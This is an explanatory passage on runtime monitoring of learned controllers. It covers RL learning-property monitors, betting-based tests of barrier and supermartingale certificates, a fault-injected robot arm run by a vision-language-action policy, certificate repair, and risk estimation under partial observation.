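A policy can pass a safety check and still have learned too little to be useful. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, propose monitors for three questions about an agent that learns in operation:

- **Has it explored enough?** The monitor estimates the environment's transition probabilities and rewards from past steps, then calculates how uncertain the policy's expected reward still is. In their example, the estimated bias must be below 5 per cent of that reward and the standard deviation below 2 per cent.
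- **How far is it from the best policy?** The monitor estimates the best achievable reward from the same data and calculates a range for the current policy's share of it. The example requires the lower end of this range to be at least 50 per cent and the upper end at least 70 per cent.
- **Will it learn in time?** The monitor predicts how many steps the agent needs to evaluate a new policy, or an old one under new rewards.

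The example is a fictional program that assigns a police patrol to one of three districts in each of six nightly shifts. With the chosen settings, each full round of updates reduces the largest possible error to at most 62.5 per cent of its previous value. Reducing it from 6 to 0.05 therefore takes at most about 10.2 rounds of six steps, so the monitor predicts 62 steps. In a simulation, about 30 were enough.

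After the environment changes, the old transition estimates no longer apply. Until the monitor has collected new data, it can predict only a very cautious upper limit. The method also works only for finite MDPs, and the monitor needs access to the policy and a record of past steps.

These monitors do not measure safety. An agent whose rewards ignore collisions could explore thoroughly, learn on time and still drive into people. The exploration check can also conflict with a shield, because it produces no result until the agent has tried every action in every state. If a shield blocks "right" at the junction, the robot never tries it and the check never finishes. Engineers would have to remove blocked actions from the monitor's list and revise it whenever a model update changes what the shield allows.

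## Testing whether a safety certificate still holds: a robot arm and a simulated hill climb

A monitor can also test whether a safety proof still holds. A proof based on a certificate requires the certificate's value to change in a certain way from one step to the next. The monitor can raise an alarm when the changes it observes no longer meet that requirement. It needs the certificate and the observed states, but not a full model of the environment.

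### Certificates that must not rise on average

For a system with chance events, a barrier certificate B gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

Mathematicians call a quantity with the third property a supermartingale. Together, the conditions ensure that a system starting in state x₀ has at most a B(x₀) chance of ever becoming unsafe. If many runs start in x₀ and each stops on reaching an unsafe state, the average of B over the runs never exceeds B(x₀). If B(x₀) is 0.2, at most 20 per cent of the runs can reach an unsafe state, where B is at least 1, because the other runs have no negative values to lower the average.

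Suppose a robot moves along a ledge marked from 0 to 10. It stops at a charging station at mark 0 and falls if it reaches mark 10. At each step it moves one mark in either direction with equal probability. If B is the robot's mark divided by 10, the average value of B stays the same from step to step, so a robot that starts at mark 2 has at most a 20 per cent chance of falling.

Now the ledge tilts, and the robot moves towards the drop with probability 0.6. B now rises by 0.02 per step on average, so the certificate no longer holds. Starting from mark 2, the robot falls in about 57 per cent of runs but still reaches the charging station in the rest, and an operator who watches one of those successful runs sees nothing wrong.

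A certificate can fail even when no run leaves the safe set. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a disturbance from step 100 onwards to a simulated oscillator with a proven certificate. In one state, the average next value of B was then 0.2032, higher than its present value of 0.1986, which is enough to invalidate the proof. None of a million disturbed runs left the safe set, so the system may still have been safe even though the certificate no longer showed it.

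### Betting against the certificate

A single step in the wrong direction disproves a certificate only in a system without chance events. When there are chance events, a monitor has to collect evidence over many steps, since even on the level ledge half of all steps raise B. If it ran an ordinary statistical test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm after every step, it would almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

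In October 2026, Cao and colleagues and Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, both addressed this problem with sequential tests based on betting. In Giacobbe and colleagues' version, the monitor works as follows:

1. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Before each step, it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only past observations.
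3. After the step, it converts the change in the certificate into a score W. The score is never below −1, and its average is zero or less if the certificate holds.
4. It multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW.
5. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm.

While the certificate holds, no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, then limits the chance of a false alarm. If a quantity starts at 1, is never negative and does not rise on average, its chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. The reason is the same as for the barrier certificate. If more than one run in 20 reached a wealth of 20 and stopped there, the average wealth would exceed 1.

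The limit applies to the whole run, however long it lasts and however often the monitor checks. Giacobbe and colleagues also prove that if a certificate fails partway through a run, the chance of an alarm before the first failure is at most δ.

### The robot on the hill

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated robot that starts at a distance of 10 from its target and stops when the distance is 1 or less. Each step moves it 0.01 forwards, or 0.01 backwards if it slips. On level ground it slips a quarter of the time, so it advances by 0.005 per step on average. The certificate is the distance to the target, which must fall by at least 0.005 per step on average. Meeting this condition proves that the robot eventually arrives.

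A hill between distances 7 and 3 makes slips more likely and is steepest at 5. On the gentlest hill tested, the robot slips 31.25 per cent of the time at the steepest point. It still moves towards the target on average there, but makes a quarter less progress than the certificate requires.

A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step −1/4. With a constant stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.375, and a forward step multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875. At the permitted slip rate of 0.25, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1.

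Raising the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5 per cent. When the wealth is 1, nine slips in a row increase it to 17.6, and a tenth slip increases it to 24.2, which triggers the alarm. If slips occur at the permitted rate, the chance that any given ten steps are all slips is less than one in a million.

Most violations are less obvious, and the wealth then grows slowly. The table shows its typical growth over a long run with the same stake:

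| Slip rate | Average factor per step | Typical change in wealth per step | Typical time from 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (permitted) | 1.000 | −2.0% | Never |
| 31.25% | 1.031 | +0.8% | About 390 steps |
| 50% | 1.125 | +9.7% | About 33 steps |

At the permitted rate, the wealth typically shrinks even though the average factor is 1, because a few lucky runs with large gains balance many small losses. A constant stake is therefore a poor choice. The robot takes about 600 steps to reach the hill, and by then the wealth would typically have fallen to a few millionths. The monitor could not raise an alarm until the wealth had recovered from this loss.

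Giacobbe and colleagues' monitors therefore choose each stake from past scores, and bet nothing when the weighted sum of those scores is zero or negative. They also reserve part of the initial wealth to start new bets at regular intervals. On the hill, a monitor that gave all stored scores equal weight raised the alarm a median of 588 steps after the robot entered the slope. For a monitor that combined five ways of favouring recent scores, the median was 492 steps. Crossing the hill takes at least 800 steps on average, so the alarm typically came when the robot was well up the slope or past the top.

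### Which violations the monitors detect

Evidence from the same place can be more useful than recent evidence. If a robot slips only at one bend and passes it once an hour, its latest scores say little about the bend, but its scores from earlier visits do. Giacobbe and colleagues compared monitors that weighted all past scores equally, favoured recent ones, or favoured those from similar states. These are results for three simulated control systems, with 50 runs each and an alarm threshold of 20:

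| Change in the system | Equal weights | Recent scores | Similar states | Median delay, similar states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating power | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3,043 observations |
| Building loses 12% of its heating power | 0 | 0 | 50 | 732 |
| Water tanks, random inflow in 35% of steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Water tanks, random inflow in 45% of steps | 0 | 0 | 34 | 28,507 |
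| Motion controller loses 5% of its feedback | 19 | 12 | 16 | Fewer than half detected |
| Motion controller loses 20% of its feedback | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,264 |

In the building with 8 per cent less heating power, the certificate's condition failed in only about a quarter of observations and held on average over the run. The first two monitors therefore detected nothing, while the third detected the states in which the condition failed. Over all 18 changes to the three systems, the monitor that favoured similar states raised an alarm in 83.8 per cent of runs, compared with 29.7 per cent for equal weights and 28.2 per cent for recent scores.

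The motion controller with 5 per cent less feedback violated its condition at every step, but most runs ended without an alarm. Ville's inequality limits false alarms and gives no assurance that the monitor will detect a real violation. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a separate result for violations that persist. If the average score stays at or above ε, no score exceeds 1, and the monitor uses a constant stake of ε/2, it raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − γ within

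N = (8/ε²) · ln(1/(δργ))

observations, where ρ is the wealth available for that bet at the start. With δ = 0.05, ρ = 1 and γ = 0.1, N is about 4,200 for an average score of 0.1 and about 424,000 for an average score of 0.01. Detection often comes much sooner than this formula promises, but the comparison shows how quickly small violations become hard to detect. The controller with 5 per cent less feedback had an average score of just under 0.01, and its runs lasted at most 32,768 observations.

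The researchers also tested 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates under changed conditions. The monitor that favoured similar states raised alarms in 43.1 per cent of runs when it tested only whether the certificate rose on average. This figure does not measure how many real violations the monitor found, because the researchers had not verified these certificates under the adapted dynamics, even without the added disturbances.

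### A robot arm with faulty commands

Cao and colleagues applied their monitor to a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action policy. This kind of policy is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack, and the safe set was a box around its workspace.

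For each task, the researchers trained a small neural network as the barrier, using 20 fault-free runs and 120 constructed unsafe states. They did not verify the barrier. The monitor sets its stakes from recent changes in the barrier's value, and the weight of each change halves in about eight steps. When the value has been falling, the monitor stops betting and its wealth stays the same.

The adaptive test works better than waiting for the barrier to reach a fixed multiple of its starting value. That simpler test is valid, but it loses wealth whenever the barrier falls. Both tests were run on the disturbed oscillator with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The simpler test raised alarms more often than that from 18 per cent of starting states, and the adaptive test did so from 82 per cent.

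The researchers introduced six faults. Three turned the arm's horizontal commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, and one combined the 90-degree turn with a motor that ignored small commands. In the other two, a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons pushed the hand. With ten starting states for each task and fault, this gave 180 faulty runs of up to 15 seconds. They compared the original policy alone, the same policy with a protective stop that locked the arm at the first alarm, and an updated policy:

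| | Original policy | With protective stop | Updated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an alarm | 137 | 137 | 33 |
| Runs that left the safe set | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Runs that completed the task | 12 | 10 | 101 |

In one run with the wine bottle and commands rotated by 180 degrees, the arm left the box at step 206 without the stop. With the stop enabled, the alarm came at step 154, 2.6 seconds earlier. Evaluating the barrier and updating the monitor took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step, less than 1 per cent of the 50-millisecond control period.

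The stop came too late when the arm left the box quickly. This happened most often with the drawer under the 25-newton force and with the bowl when the commands were turned by 137 or 180 degrees. In these cases the arm left within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before the monitor had enough evidence. A faster computer would not help, because the delay came from collecting observations rather than from computation.

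At least 54 of the 137 runs with an alarm would have stayed inside the box anyway. Under the 10-newton force, no run left the box, but half raised an alarm, and the stop reduced completed tasks from 12 to 10. An alarm means the observations no longer support the certificate. It does not measure how close the arm is to the edge of the box. The arm can also approach the edge without an alarm if the barrier has not risen in a way that gives enough evidence.

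The protective stop suits an arm that can safely stay where it is, while an aircraft would need a fallback controller instead.

### Choosing between early alarms and false alarms

The arm's results depend on an alarm threshold that changes during the run. For the main experiment, the researchers chose an "impatient" threshold, which starts low and rises. They also tested a constant threshold and a "patient" one, which starts high and falls. All three reach 10 at the end of the run:

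| Threshold | Value at the start | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the safe set despite the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 3.7 | 27% | 19 |
| Constant | 10 | 10% | 40 |
| Patient | 546 | 10% | 65 |

The best safety result therefore came with a false-alarm limit of 27 per cent, well above the nominal 10 per cent. Even that limit applies only if the barrier is valid for the fault-free arm, which nobody has shown. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, which is encouraging, but if the true false-alarm rate were 9 per cent, 30 runs would still produce no alarms about 6 per cent of the time.

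A patient threshold makes more sense when harmless disturbances, such as the brief swaying of a drone after take-off, are common at the start. A lower threshold detects changes faster, but Cao and colleagues prove that if a threshold fixed in advance ever drops below the constant one, it cannot guarantee the original false-alarm level for every possible pattern of evidence.

The monitor also resets its wealth to 1 at the start of each run, so its false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent over 100 runs, engineers could allow 0.05 per cent per run. If the alarm threshold is constant within each run, this would raise it from a wealth of 20 to 2,000, and the monitor would take longer to detect real violations.

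### Why a policy update needs a new look at the certificate

The microgrid's certificate stayed valid when training changed its policy, because the certificate described the fallback controller. The arm's barrier describes the arm under the learned policy, so a policy update can invalidate it. The barrier's third condition concerns the average of B over possible next states, which depend on the action the policy chooses. On the level ledge, a policy update that makes the robot step towards the drop 60 per cent of the time raises the average of B by 0.02 per step, as the tilt did.

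Cao and colleagues compensated for the faults without retraining π0.5 itself. They used three additional runs per task and fault to estimate how the fault changed the arm's response to a command, then corrected later commands accordingly. If a fault turns every movement by 90 degrees, the correction first turns the command 90 degrees the other way. This method did not require knowing which fault had occurred.

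The correction raised the number of completed tasks from 12 to 101 out of 180 (56 per cent), compared with 26 out of 30 (87 per cent) without faults. It worked least well for commands turned by 137 or 180 degrees, partly because early alarms had stopped data collection too soon. In the bowl task with these two faults, the impatient monitor stopped data collection after 23 to 38 steps, and only 1 of 20 corrected runs succeeded. With the constant threshold, the program had more data and 16 runs succeeded. A designer who wants both early stops and a good repair may have to collect the repair data separately, in a simulator or at low speed.

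The researchers kept the old barrier after this update. It raised an alarm in 33 runs, only one of which completed its task. The lack of an alarm in the other 147 runs does not prove the barrier is valid for the corrected policy, because a monitor can miss violations.

In a smaller simulated system, the researchers retrained the policy and the barrier together. Before retraining, 42.88 per cent of runs left the safe set, and stopping runs at the alarm lowered this to 22.69 per cent. After retraining, 0.04 per cent left the safe set and no run raised an alarm. Like the original, the new barrier came from data, so engineers would still have to verify it before using it as a proof. For the disturbed oscillator, which has no policy to update, retraining the barrier alone reduced the share of runs with an alarm from 47 per cent to zero.

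### Repairing a policy and its certificate together

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) also uses monitoring data to repair the policy and the certificate, but for systems without chance events. The barrier's value, as in the Have Leash filter, is allowed to fall only slowly as it approaches zero. The monitor compares two consecutive observations to estimate how fast the value is falling, so it can flag a dangerous approach before a collision without requiring the equations of motion.

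The repair repeats three steps. The program runs the policy from many starting states, stores every state where the monitor finds a violation, and retrains the policy and the barrier on those states. If the policy already works well, the program can retrain only the barrier, as Yu and colleagues did for a simulated ship on a river.

They also tested the method on a simulated delivery drone that flew among 1,024 others:

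| Policy | Share of time outside unsafe states | Share of time the barrier meets its limit on falling |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Retrained only on states where the drone was already unsafe | 96.61% | Not applicable |
| Retrained on violations of the barrier's conditions as well | 99.13% | 90.66% |

The comparison supports monitoring the certificate as well as accidents. But in a two-minute flight, the repaired drone spent about one second in unsafe states on average, and its barrier value broke the limit on how much it may fall more than 9 per cent of the time. A barrier with such violations cannot prove the drone safe. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for repaired policies and recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90 per cent of the time.

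A second version of their monitor estimates how soon a violation could occur if the drone accelerated towards it as hard as possible. In the example runs, the predicted barrier violation came before the predicted entry into an unsafe state. Operators could use such a warning during a flight, but Yu and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Estimating risk when the state is only partly visible

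A program can evaluate these certificates only if it knows the state. For example, an aircraft's cameras may show a vehicle near the runway during final approach without revealing the vehicle's exact position. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (February 2026), Skurka, Junges and colleagues instead estimate the risk from the sequence of observations.

The monitor uses a hidden Markov model, which describes how the true state changes and how likely each observation is in each state. It calculates which states are plausible given the observations so far, and then the probability of a safety violation within a fixed horizon. Each transition probability is a range, and the monitor reports the highest risk the ranges allow.

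Suppose the probability that a vehicle is on the runway is between 0.1 and 0.3. The camera reports a vehicle 80 per cent of the time when one is there and 10 per cent of the time when none is. After such a report, the probability that a vehicle is there is between 0.47 and 0.77. If landing with a vehicle on the runway leads to a near-collision half the time, the risk of a near-collision is between 0.24 and 0.39. The monitor uses the higher figure, which exceeds its limit of 0.3, so it raises an alarm.

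Skurka and colleagues learn the ranges from simulation runs with the same kind of estimator as Brorholt and colleagues' learning shield. The program then collects more runs in situations where the gap between the lowest and highest risk is still wide.

In a test with two moving robots, a monitor that used single-value estimates underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the monitor that used ranges almost always overestimated it. In a larger version of that test, with 2,161 states, each risk estimate took about 20 milliseconds with ranges and 1.8 milliseconds with single values. For the two largest airport models, with 10,760 and 21,520 states, none of the learned monitors produced risk estimates close to the ideal ones.

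Leaving out relevant variables can also make the cautious monitor underestimate the risk, as it did in a simplified board game. A change in the environment can have the same effect, because Skurka and colleagues learn the ranges before deployment.
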